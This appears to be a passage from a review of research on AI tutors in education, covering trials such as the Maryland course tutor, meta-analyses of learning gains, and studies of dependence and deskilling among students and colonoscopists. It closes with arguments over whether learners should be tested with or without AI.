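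The best-known trial of an AI tutor in ordinary university courses found lower grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. According to Barshay, the provost had asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students.

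The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that each instructor chose, such as readings and slides. Instructors could set it to answer directly or to guide students towards an answer.

Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Homework scores were no better, and by some estimates they were worse.

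Students with access also did less on the course website. In sections of the same course, they viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD), were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and had far less recorded participation (−0.90 SD), which covers discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes. Some of this could be harmless, since a student who asks the tutor when an essay is due doesn't need to open the course page. Doing fewer quizzes and discussions is less likely to be harmless, because students learn by doing them. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked the instructor fewer questions.

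The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. If that is right, a tool meant to give everyone a private tutor would widen the existing gap between these students and others.

### Why 2,379 students are fewer than they seem

The researchers randomised instructors rather than students. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then chose at random which of them would have the tutor in their classes. This meant that keen instructors couldn't volunteer for the tutor, and that students couldn't pass its answers to classmates in the comparison group, since everyone in a class was in the same group.

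The disadvantage, as in the Bocconi experiment, is that everyone in a class shares one instructor's lectures, exams and marking, so a strict marker lowers about 80 grades. Suppose that differences between instructors account for a tenth of the variation in grades. With 15 instructors in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.24 SD in either direction even if the tutor had no effect. If the researchers had assigned the same students individually, chance gaps would rarely have exceeded 0.08 SD.

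Comparing sections of the same course removes some of this noise, because it avoids comparing a physics exam with an English essay. But it also excludes courses that had no exact match, so the 0.37 SD figure is based on fewer instructors than the 0.29 SD figure.

Recorded participation has a similar weakness. The number of quizzes students take depends largely on how many their instructor sets. If a few instructors in the comparison group ran weekly quizzes online and instructors in the other group did not, recorded participation would differ even if students in both groups were equally diligent.

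### Could a tutor that few people used lower everyone's grades?

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the trial doesn't support its main claims. His best evidence is in the trial's own paper. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and roughly 40% of those had only one session. Most use was in one or two science courses, around exam dates.

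The arithmetic supports him. For 15% of students to pull down the average by 0.29 SD, each of them would have to lose about 1.9 SD, enough to drop from the middle of the class to around the 3rd percentile. A few questions to a chatbot could not plausibly do that. So if the fall in grades was real, it must have included many students who never opened the tutor.

A tutor can affect people who don't use it, so Bartanen goes slightly too far in thinking that a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings at this point. Students might take an official chatbot on the course page as a sign that AI is acceptable for coursework, and then use ChatGPT more often. Instructors might put less effort into their own online activities. Liu, Sweet and colleagues also say that readers must consider the wider AI environment. But a chance difference between instructors would explain the same pattern with fewer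 assumptions.

The homework scores are another reason for doubt. In Turkey and China, students who delegated their work did better on the practice but worse on the exams. In Maryland, homework scores did not rise, so if the tutor did harm, copied homework probably wasn't the cause.

Bartanen also objects to the word "tutoring". The default was to answer directly, and only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice and test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades, but much better evidence that most students will ignore a tutor that isn't built into the course, and that those who use it will mostly want answers.

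### Middle-school students who did use it

In the same month, Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a study of Goblins, a maths website. Barshay reports that 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor helped students step by step, using text, speech or a shared whiteboard. Students could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in Spanish if they preferred.

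Students who solved at least two problems a week in Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students who practise regularly may be more motivated, so this doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equates 0.11 SD with about three months of learning. Chung and colleagues used a much more generous rate for their course in Taipei, so such conversions deserve little weight.

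Half of the students reached two problems a week, which is a low threshold, and only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, close to the usual 5%. Still, a tutor that comes with assigned problems has an advantage over one that is simply available on a course page. Students in Arizona encountered the AI while doing work their teacher expected, whereas students in Maryland had to think of a reason to open it.

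### Keeping a teacher in the loop

Giving the AI to the teacher is one way to avoid both neglect and copying. While a human maths tutor works with a student, Tutor CoPilot suggests what an expert might say next. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, summarises a two-month trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 students from schools in poor areas. Access to Tutor CoPilot raised the share of students who mastered a lesson's topic by between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the group. Students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most.

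In that trial, only the tutor could see the AI, so the students could not ask it for an answer. They still had to solve the problem, and the tutor still had to decide whether the AI's suggestion suited them.

*Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* also describes a system that reverses the roles. Google's LearnLM replies to the student, and a human tutor reviews each reply. In a trial with 165 students at five British schools, those who had the supervised AI did at least as well as those with human tutors, and better on new topics. It would be useful to know how much the supervisors contributed. The AI might have done as well alone if they approved nearly everything, but catching even a few bad errors may have mattered a great deal.

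Contractor and Reyes describe two other trials in which a teacher ran the session while students used the AI themselves. De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied 759 secondary students in Nigeria, some of whom practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in after-school sessions that teachers guided. On a later test without AI, those students scored 0.24 SD higher in English than the comparison group. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's ordinary end-of-term exam, which is impressive because the researchers hadn't designed that exam around the programme. However, the sessions were in addition to regular classes, so extra practice may explain part of the gain.

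Extra time is a less likely explanation in Sierra Leone. There, the LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 maths classes either to normal lessons or to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students using it worked in pairs towards objectives set by the teacher, and the class discussed the work together. When tested without AI, they scored 0.26 SD higher than students in normal lessons. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

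The teacher had a smaller role in trials of Medly, a British platform for students preparing for GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some students to do one Medly activity of about 30 minutes each week for four weeks. The program set exam questions in biology, chemistry or physics, marked the written answers by the exam board's criteria, and adjusted the difficulty. The other students revised the same topic for the same time in any way they liked, and at least some used other revision websites.

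On a test worth 35 marks, Medly users averaged 14.0 and the comparison group 11.4, a difference of 0.33 SD. But only 644 of the 929 students who began the trial took the final test, and more were missing from the comparison group (33%) than from the Medly group (28%). An AI marked the tests and the students' own teachers checked the marks, perhaps knowing who had used Medly. The company behind Medly also paid for the evaluation. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional, which seems right. Medly users had practised writing exam answers, exactly what the test required, while some of the other students may only have reread their notes.

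| Trial | How students came to use the AI | Difference from comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Optional, on the course website | −0.29 to −0.37 SD (final grades) |
| Tennessee (Khanmigo) | Optional, during required maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per school year |
| Nigeria | Teacher-guided sessions after school | +0.21 to +0.24 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons | +0.26 SD |
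| England (Medly) | One set activity a week | +0.33 SD |

The gains are larger where someone arranged for students to use the AI. But the trials also differ in country, subject, length and test, so the table can't show that the arrangement caused the larger gains. The two smallest or negative results come from broad measures (final grades and national percentile ranks), which are harder to change than scores on a single-topic test.

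A teacher's involvement doesn't guarantee that AI will help students learn. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Sungu and colleagues (2026) in which Turkish teachers received a general chatbot for a semester, for tasks such as planning lessons and writing tests. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of teachers whose classes had previously been below average. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce teaching materials, which they changed little.

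Weaker teachers did worse with a chatbot in Turkey, while weaker tutors benefited most from Tutor CoPilot. One possible explanation is that a tutor who reads a suggestion mid-lesson has to connect it with what the student has just said, but a teacher can print a worksheet without thinking much about any student. Teachers, like students, can delegate their work to AI, and in Turkey the students were worse off for it.

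Supervision that only gets students to log in may not be enough either. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, a summary of research from the SCALE Initiative, concludes that adding human oversight to AI tutoring increases students' engagement but not their achievement. Besides supervising, the teachers in Sierra Leone set the objectives and led the discussion.

### The average across the experiments

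Contractor and Reyes pooled the results of other experiments to see whether their own was unusual. They found 14 randomised experiments that gave students a test without AI, had a comparison group with no AI, and involved at least 50 people. On average, students who had studied with AI scored 0.19 SD higher, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. For comparison, the median effect in 747 randomised trials of all kinds of educational programmes is 0.10 SD.

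The range from 0.08 to 0.29 describes the uncertainty about the average and is little help in predicting what a particular tool will do. Individual results ran from −0.19 SD for GPT Base in Turkey to +0.86 SD for the construction students whom Hou and colleagues gave a set sequence of prompts. Contractor and Reyes also combined each study's results into one, so GPT Base and GPT Tutor count as a single result in the average even though they were built to do different things.

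The inclusion rules also matter because they exclude three of the four studies that found students or workers learning less when they handed work to AI. Two of those tested adults who weren't recruited as students, and the third, in China, wasn't randomised. The Maryland and Tennessee trials aren't among the 14 included studies either. In most of the 14, researchers or teachers had set aside time for students to work with the AI. The average of 0.19 SD is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of organised AI-assisted study, but it is probably too high for a chatbot that a school just makes available.

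*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), a separate review of programming courses, found a similar but less certain effect. It pooled 11 results from 10 studies and estimated an effect of 0.14 SD, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47. That range is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or moderate harm.

Walker and colleagues looked for studies that could support a conclusion about cause and effect, rather than calculating an average. They found 52, up from 20 in their previous review eight months earlier. Of the 868 new papers they screened, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and only 32 passed the final check. Only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, and most of the rest were at universities.

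They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when it produces their work, though neither use has consistent effects. Students often enjoyed AI tools that didn't improve their learning. Results on the timing of help were also mixed, as they were for the chess players and the Berlin students.

One of the new studies goes against the common advice that a tutor should withhold answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on their work. Students who immediately received the right answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The conflict with the advice is smaller than it seems, because an answer does the most harm when it comes before the learner has tried, and here, as in the chess app, the feedback came after an attempt.

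Most of the review's papers are preprints, and a language model did the first round of screening, so it may have rejected good studies before anyone read them. There is also little evidence on how long gains last. The longest follow-up with a positive result was about a week. In the longest follow-up overall, by Barcaui (2025), 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT, and those without it did better on a surprise test 45 days later. They had also spent 5.8 hours preparing, compared with 3.2 for the ChatGPT users, so study time may explain the difference.

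### Why some reviews report much larger effects

Some meta-analyses of ChatGPT give averages several times as large as 0.19 SD. In the most widely quoted, Wang and Fan (2025) reported that ChatGPT improved "learning performance" by 0.867 SD, which would lift an average student to about the 81st percentile. They recommended using ChatGPT widely in schools and universities. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists many mistakes they made in copying data from the original studies. GovTech reports that the journal retracted Wang and Fan's article on 22 April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis".

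A meta-analysis can copy every number correctly and still exaggerate how much people learned, most simply by counting work done with AI as learning, as Yan and colleagues pointed out. In an experiment that Contractor and Reyes describe, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom had an AI that wrote code. During the lessons, the AI group did 1.67 SD better than the group without it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group did 0.05 SD worse, and a week later its only advantage was a doubtful one in modifying existing code. A reviewer who used the scores from the lessons would report a very large gain in learning.

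Weak comparisons also inflate the results. *ChatGPT in Education* (Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues) and *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) both argue that studies comparing a class using ChatGPT with a class taught the usual way often confuse the effect of the technology with the effect of the teaching. A teacher who introduces ChatGPT usually plans new lessons around it, with different exercises and more feedback. If the other class keeps the old lessons, nobody can tell which of the changes helped.

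Hou and colleagues' experiment shows how large this confusion could be. Students with AI and a guided sequence of prompts gained 0.86 SD more than students who reviewed lecture slides, while students with the same AI and no guidance gained only 0.09 SD more. If the researchers had left out the unguided group, the full 0.86 SD would have looked like an effect of AI. But nobody tested the slides with similar guidance, so we don't know whether the AI was needed.

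Short and small studies add to the exaggeration. Tests on the day of the lesson can overstate learning, and a new tool may hold students' attention only while it is new. Ozturk and colleagues (2026) sent personalised AI messages all semester to some of the 28,833 students in a Turkish online economics course. Their scores rose modestly in the midterm exam but not significantly in the final.

Small studies can also overstate effects. With 35 students in each group, a difference has to reach nearly 0.5 SD to pass the usual test of significance. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies in print will average more than 0.5 SD, even if the true effect is 0.19. Pooling them narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias.

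These faults seem to be common. According to the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado, Bartoš and coauthors examined a much larger set of meta-analyses on AI and learning and found reason to doubt the quality of many of them.

### Results from older models

Nearly all of these trials used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Kazemitabaar's beginners had Codex, several of the medical and programming studies used GPT-3.5, the Turkish maths students had GPT-4, and the Maryland and Middlebury students had GPT-4o. Contractor and Reyes later used Claude Fable 5.1, a far more capable model, to sort their students' GPT-4o chats.

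Some results should improve with better models. In the Turkish study, GPT Base got the practice problems wrong about half the time, whereas a current model would almost always get them right. A current model can also read a student's handwriting, hold a spoken conversation and find the mistake in a calculation, so it should explain better.

The same improvements make delegation easier. A student who used GPT-3.5 for an essay or a program often had to repair the result and learned something from doing so, but a current model can finish the assignment well enough to hand in. In Contractor and Reyes's mathematical model, an AI that writes better essays leads more students to delegate. So the gain from tutoring and the loss from delegation may both have grown since these experiments, and we can't tell from an average of 0.19 SD from older models which has grown more.

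Findings about students should last longer than findings about software. Students who skip practice will miss what it would have taught them, whichever model does the work. In Tennessee, students rarely asked Khanmigo anything, and there is little reason to think a more capable version would have changed that. A tutor that starts the conversation, or that a teacher has made part of the lesson, might change it.

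The comparison groups are changing as well. The students in Maryland who didn't get the university's tutor could presumably still open ChatGPT, so the trial compared a course with an official chatbot to one with only unofficial ones. Researchers can forbid AI during an hour in a laboratory but can hardly do so for a whole semester, so future trials in real courses will mostly compare one way of using AI with another.

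Harrison and colleagues call this a "moving intervention", because a product's model, feedback and interface may all change before anyone publishes a trial of it. They propose running many short randomised trials in ordinary classes, recording which version students used each time, and combining the results as the product changes. They also distinguish the software, which changes quickly, from its teaching methods, such as adaptive practice and feedback, which change more slowly. If feedback on written answers keeps helping through several versions of Medly, teachers can have some confidence that it will help in the next one.

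Repeating a four-week trial with each new version would be better than waiting years for a single large trial, but it can't uncover an effect that takes much longer than four weeks to develop. In China, students' losses on entrance exams took about two years to appear in full.

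## Dependence and loss of skill over months and years

A student who has used a chatbot every day for two years may depend on it, or may just find it useful. People use the word "dependence" for several different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | A student opens a chatbot every day | Records of how often she uses it |
| Over-reliance | She wants to learn algebra but copies answers she could have worked out | What she asked for, what she wanted to achieve, and how she would have done without the help |
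| Failure to acquire a skill | She never learns to solve quadratic equations | A test without AI, and similar students who studied without it |
| Loss of a skill | She could solve them before she used AI and now she can't | Tests without AI from before and after, and similar students who didn't use it |

Frequent use of AI isn't harmful in itself. A student who asks for explanations every evening uses AI more than one who has it write an essay each month, but the first student probably learns more.

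Over-reliance is harder to measure. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. In research on decision aids, over-reliance usually means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. That definition doesn't suit learners, who can miss useful practice even when the answer they copy is correct.

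Researchers also need a later test to show that someone has lost a skill, because only a lasting loss would be atrophy. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender allows for atrophy.

### Eleven quarters of maths after ChatGPT

Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million records of students working on topics in ALEKS, a commercial maths platform that adapts to what each student knows. The records run from 2015 to 2025, including eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. ALEKS added no generative AI during that time, and the researchers couldn't see whether students used a chatbot in another window.

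They therefore compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to give to a chatbot, because students had to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become weaker or the platform had become faster, the time spent on both types should have changed. If students were copying answers from chatbots, they should have sped up mainly on word problems.

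The researchers estimated how quickly the gap between word problems and graph problems widened after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for each topic's usual difficulty and for changes that affected all topics in a given quarter. Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, that compounds to a relative fall of about 27% (0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73).

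| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% (could be chance) |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which maths course a student should start with, and some students take it under supervision while others take it alone. Unsupervised students came to spend 12% less time on word problems relative to graph problems, while the change among supervised students was almost exactly zero. This is good evidence that the unsupervised students were using AI, since students who had become faster at word problems would have been faster under supervision too.

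To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues used the one question in thirty that the placement test picks at random, because the platform chooses the others according to how well the student is doing, which could distort the comparison. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. A student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would instead have about a 53% chance. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance to about 74%.

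The evidence about learning is weaker than the evidence about time. It comes from only 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, and the plausible range for the fall in the odds is 2% to 44%. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times. A difference at least as large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or in 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

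Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation without AI fits both the fall in supervised scores and the rise in unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes. If students' reading had been getting worse for unrelated reasons, they would do worse on word problems under supervision but could still copy the answers from a chatbot at home. So the rise in unsupervised scores is evidence that students used AI during those tests, but it doesn't establish that studying with AI caused the fall in supervised scores. The researchers found no sign of an earlier decline, but their data on these questions begin in mid-2020, little more than two years before ChatGPT.

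The records of study time and the test results also came from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether a student who copied homework later failed a question. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, that wouldn't show that anyone lost a skill. Different students took the test each year, so the later students' worse results on word problems are better explained by a failure to learn the skill than by a loss of it. This method will also be harder to use in future, because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate web pages, so students can give them both types of problem.

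### Taking away prompts after four weeks

In *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (2024), Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues followed the same students before and after they lost an AI's help. The experiment took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and used much simpler software. Students in ten courses reviewed learning materials that other students had made. If a review was too general or too much like the student's earlier ones, the AI prompted the student to improve it.

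All the students had these prompts for four weeks. For the next four, the researchers randomly divided 1,625 students into groups that kept the prompts, lost them, had a self-monitoring checklist instead, or had both. Hedrih (2024) reports in *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* that students who lost the prompts wrote shorter, less relevant and more repetitive reviews than those who kept them. Darvishi and colleagues write that the checklist could help make up for losing the prompts but was less effective than the AI, while Hedrih describes the reviews in that group as similarly poor. Students with both the prompts and the checklist did not do significantly better than students with the prompts alone.

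Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. However, every student had the AI's prompts from the beginning, so we don't know how good their reviews would have been without them. Students could have improved a lot with the prompts, retained half of that improvement after losing them, and still done worse than those who kept them. To measure how much students learned, the researchers would have needed a group that never had the prompts.

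The students may also have known how to write a detailed review but stopped bothering once no program was checking their work. The program never wrote anything for them, and their reviews still got worse without it. Designing an AI tutor to withhold answers may therefore not be enough to make people keep up a good habit by themselves.

### Doctors who looked for polyps with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already had comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

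In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI program that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these with examinations from the three months before the program was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards.

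*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. The colonoscopy study includes a measurement from before AI, which Darvishi and colleagues lacked, but it has no comparison group of clinics without AI. That is a serious problem because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

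Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. But they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, or of why 37% of the patients had come. In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors had lost more skill than the program made up for, but we would also expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

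The rate also fell more for the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than for the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2% to 22.4% could be chance. With so few doctors, one or two might account for much of the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

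A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

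| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's rate was almost the same at the end as at the start. The experienced doctors' rate also changed very little, and their results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish decline.

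Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen may watch less closely on days when the program is off, then watch as closely as before once it is permanently removed. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, though still dangerous for patients.

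The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It had no group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors took part for about two years, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors' patients also tended to be older by then. Older people have more polyps, and the before-and-after comparison didn't adjust for age, so this could also have hidden a loss. The trial's measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas didn't change, so the doctors there may mostly have missed smaller growths that the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

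Doctors who train with AI might never acquire the skill in the first place. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later did better on measures of quality. But the study included only six doctors and did not assign them to their training at random. People may also learn more from a program that marks a polyp than from a chatbot that writes an essay, because they still see the polyp and learn what to look for.

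### What surveys can and can't establish

Asking people about their use of AI is much easier than testing them for years, so many studies use questionnaires. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, collected 565 empirical studies of digital technology and another 22 on AI. They deliberately looked for harm, to learn how bad it might be, so their review can't show whether technology does more harm than good. All the AI studies took measurements at a single time, although two also had parts that lasted weeks. Most compared people who used AI more with people who used it less.

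Research on screen time shows why comparing heavier and lighter users of a technology can mislead. Children who spend more time on screens often score lower on tests of language and thinking. But children of less educated parents tend to have more screen time and to score lower. When researchers adjust for parents' education, the association often shrinks a great deal and sometimes disappears. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Parents may give more screen time to children who already have trouble paying attention, and students may turn to AI because they are struggling.

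The review includes a claim that learning with ChatGPT tends to decline after about eight weeks, but this is based on Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, which the journal has since retracted.

Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 students in AI-related courses at an American university for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*. They distinguished "cognitive reliance" (using AI for work such as organising ideas or solving problems) from "early reliance" (turning to AI before thinking for themselves, searching or asking an instructor). Students with more early reliance reported greater academic benefit, but also more harm, such as weaker critical thinking and lower motivation.

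Both reports could be accurate, since a student may get better marks while thinking less. But the questions also overlap. On the scale for early reliance, students rate whether AI explains concepts better than the instructor, and those who think it does are likely to report benefits too. The link between early reliance and harm was strongest among students who said they evaluated AI's output carefully. They may just be more likely to notice harm than other students, without suffering more of it.

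In a survey, students who used several AI tools were less confident about working without AI than students who used one. The survey can't show whether the tools reduced their confidence or less confident students looked for more tools. None of the students took a test, so it also can't show whether those who used several tools were less able to work without AI.

Some researchers draw conclusions that students' self-ratings can't support. *Profiles of AI Dependency* (2026), a survey of students in the Philippines, describes one group's "growing dependency on AI" based on such ratings, but researchers would have to survey the same students again later to show growth. Students may also hide their use. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it.

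Surveys and interviews are better for learning why people use AI as they do. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), some university students said they thought about a problem first and asked AI only when they were stuck. Others said they relied on it more, or thought less for themselves, when a deadline was close. The same student could describe useful help on one task and dependence on another. These interviews don't demonstrate cognitive decline, as the paper states, but they suggest that researchers should record deadlines and tasks as well as hours of use.

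### How dependence could grow

Dependence might feed on itself. A student gets help and so practises less, which leaves her less skilled or less confident, so she asks for more help. Krakauer's mathematical model includes a loop of this kind, and Žnidarič and colleagues found many papers that argue for one, but most of those arguments are conceptual. Researchers have tested some of the links much better than others:

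| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Help leads to less practice | Randomised experiment: chess players who could request the best move played fewer training games |
| Less practice leads to lower skill | Randomised experiments on recall, and lower test scores after people used AI that gave answers |
| Lower skill or confidence leads to more help | Correlations only: weaker puzzle solvers asked for help more often, and students who used several AI tools felt less confident without AI |
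| The whole loop repeats in the same people | No direct test in any of these studies |

People can also ask for more help without losing skill. The chess players' requests more than doubled over 12 weeks while their chess improved, so declining skill can't explain the rise. Habit or temptation seems more likely. People may also ask for help because they have become less willing to struggle, as Liu and colleagues found mixed evidence that people give up sooner after using AI.

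*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues that comes closer to measuring a decline over time. For four weeks, people had repeated conversations with an AI, and the researchers tested them before and after its help. Their accuracy before the help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI fell from week to week. But no group did the same four weeks without AI, so boredom could also explain the fall.

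Even if every link in this loop is real, dependence need not keep growing. Suppose a student begins using AI for one extra hour a week, and the practice she misses leads her to add another half hour, then a quarter, and so on. Her extra use levels off at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 hours a week. If each extra hour led to more than one further hour, her use would keep rising until AI was doing all the work she could give it. In China, students' scores on monthly exams reached their lowest point about six months after they adopted AI. This is more consistent with dependence that levels off than with dependence that keeps growing, although exam scores are only indirect evidence of how much the students relied on AI.

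To test the loop directly, researchers would have to measure people's skill before they had AI, give it to a random half, and then record their requests, practice, confidence and unaided scores every month. At the end, they would have to take the AI away and test everyone again some months later, because a skill that comes back after a few weeks of ordinary practice was never really lost. Budzyń and colleagues call for a similar study in medicine, a randomised crossover trial in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

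## Whether learners should be tested with or without their AI

Most researchers who study AI and learning take the AI away before the final test. This seems unfair if the AI is part of the student's mind, as the extended mind thesis allows. In the thesis's best-known example, Otto has memory loss and relies on a notebook, while Inga relies on her own memory. Taking away Otto's notebook before asking him for a museum's address would be like questioning Inga with part of her brain switched off. On this view, if a student's score without the AI falls, that might mean only that she now does some of her thinking with it, which need not be a loss.

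Schools already accept a mild version of this argument. *Should Students Use the Web During Exams?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that no one asks students to hand in their pen and paper before an exam. An "unassisted" exam excludes only some tools, and someone has to decide which ones.

### The case for testing students with their AI

Perkins complained that schools let students study with textbooks, encyclopedias and notes, then examine them with little more than pencil and paper. He objected that people outside school have tools around them, so the exam doesn't resemble what school is supposed to prepare students for. He also argued that using tools well is a skill that many students lack and schools rarely teach. If no exam allows AI, teachers and students have less reason to practise using it well.

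Denmark has tried something close to what Perkins wanted. *Distributed learning* (Heersmink and Knight, 2018) describes high-school exams in which students can use most of the internet, except sites that would let them contact each other. In maths, students look up formulae and check their results on calculation websites. In Danish, they interpret and combine sources such as political speeches and film clips. Heersmink and Knight call this a promising start because they think exams focus too much on what students can do unaided, but the paper doesn't report what the students learned. These exams also began long before ChatGPT. Students with a search engine still had to choose the sources and write the answer, but a chatbot can now do both.

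Hernández-Orallo, in *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, imagines a future in which AI has every human skill. Schools that train students for jobs "safe" from automation may then find no such jobs left. He expects people to work mostly together with machines, and proposes judging their skills by what they contribute to the human-machine teams they are likely to join.

The simplest measure of a learner's contribution would be the team's score minus what the AI scores alone. Suppose an AI scores 85 alone. Ana scores 70 alone and 85 with the AI, while Ben scores 60 alone and 90 with it. An unassisted exam ranks Ana first, but Ben adds five points to the AI's score and Ana adds none. An employer who uses that AI has a good reason to prefer Ben.

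This measure is flawed because it depends on the AI. If the school switches to a model that scores 97, Ben may start to lower the joint score, and a student who copies every answer will then beat him without contributing anything. Hernández-Orallo seems to care about more than output. He thinks some skills will remain useful to people who want to understand and influence their world, and a student who copies everything isn't learning to do either.

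### The case for testing them without it

One argument for unassisted tests is that tools fail. *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension* (Cassinadri, 2024) cites two studies in which some pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft flew poorly by hand. This argument applies mainly to skills that people may need urgently, as pilots do when an autopilot fails, because a student whose chatbot goes offline can usually wait for it to come back.

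People also need knowledge to judge what an AI tells them. Heersmink and colleagues argue that users have little evidence of how much to trust a chatbot, so what they already know about the subject is often their best check. An assisted exam may not show that a student lacks this knowledge, because she can score well whenever the AI is right. As AI improves, she will need the knowledge less often, but an ordinary assisted exam will also be less likely to show that she lacks it.

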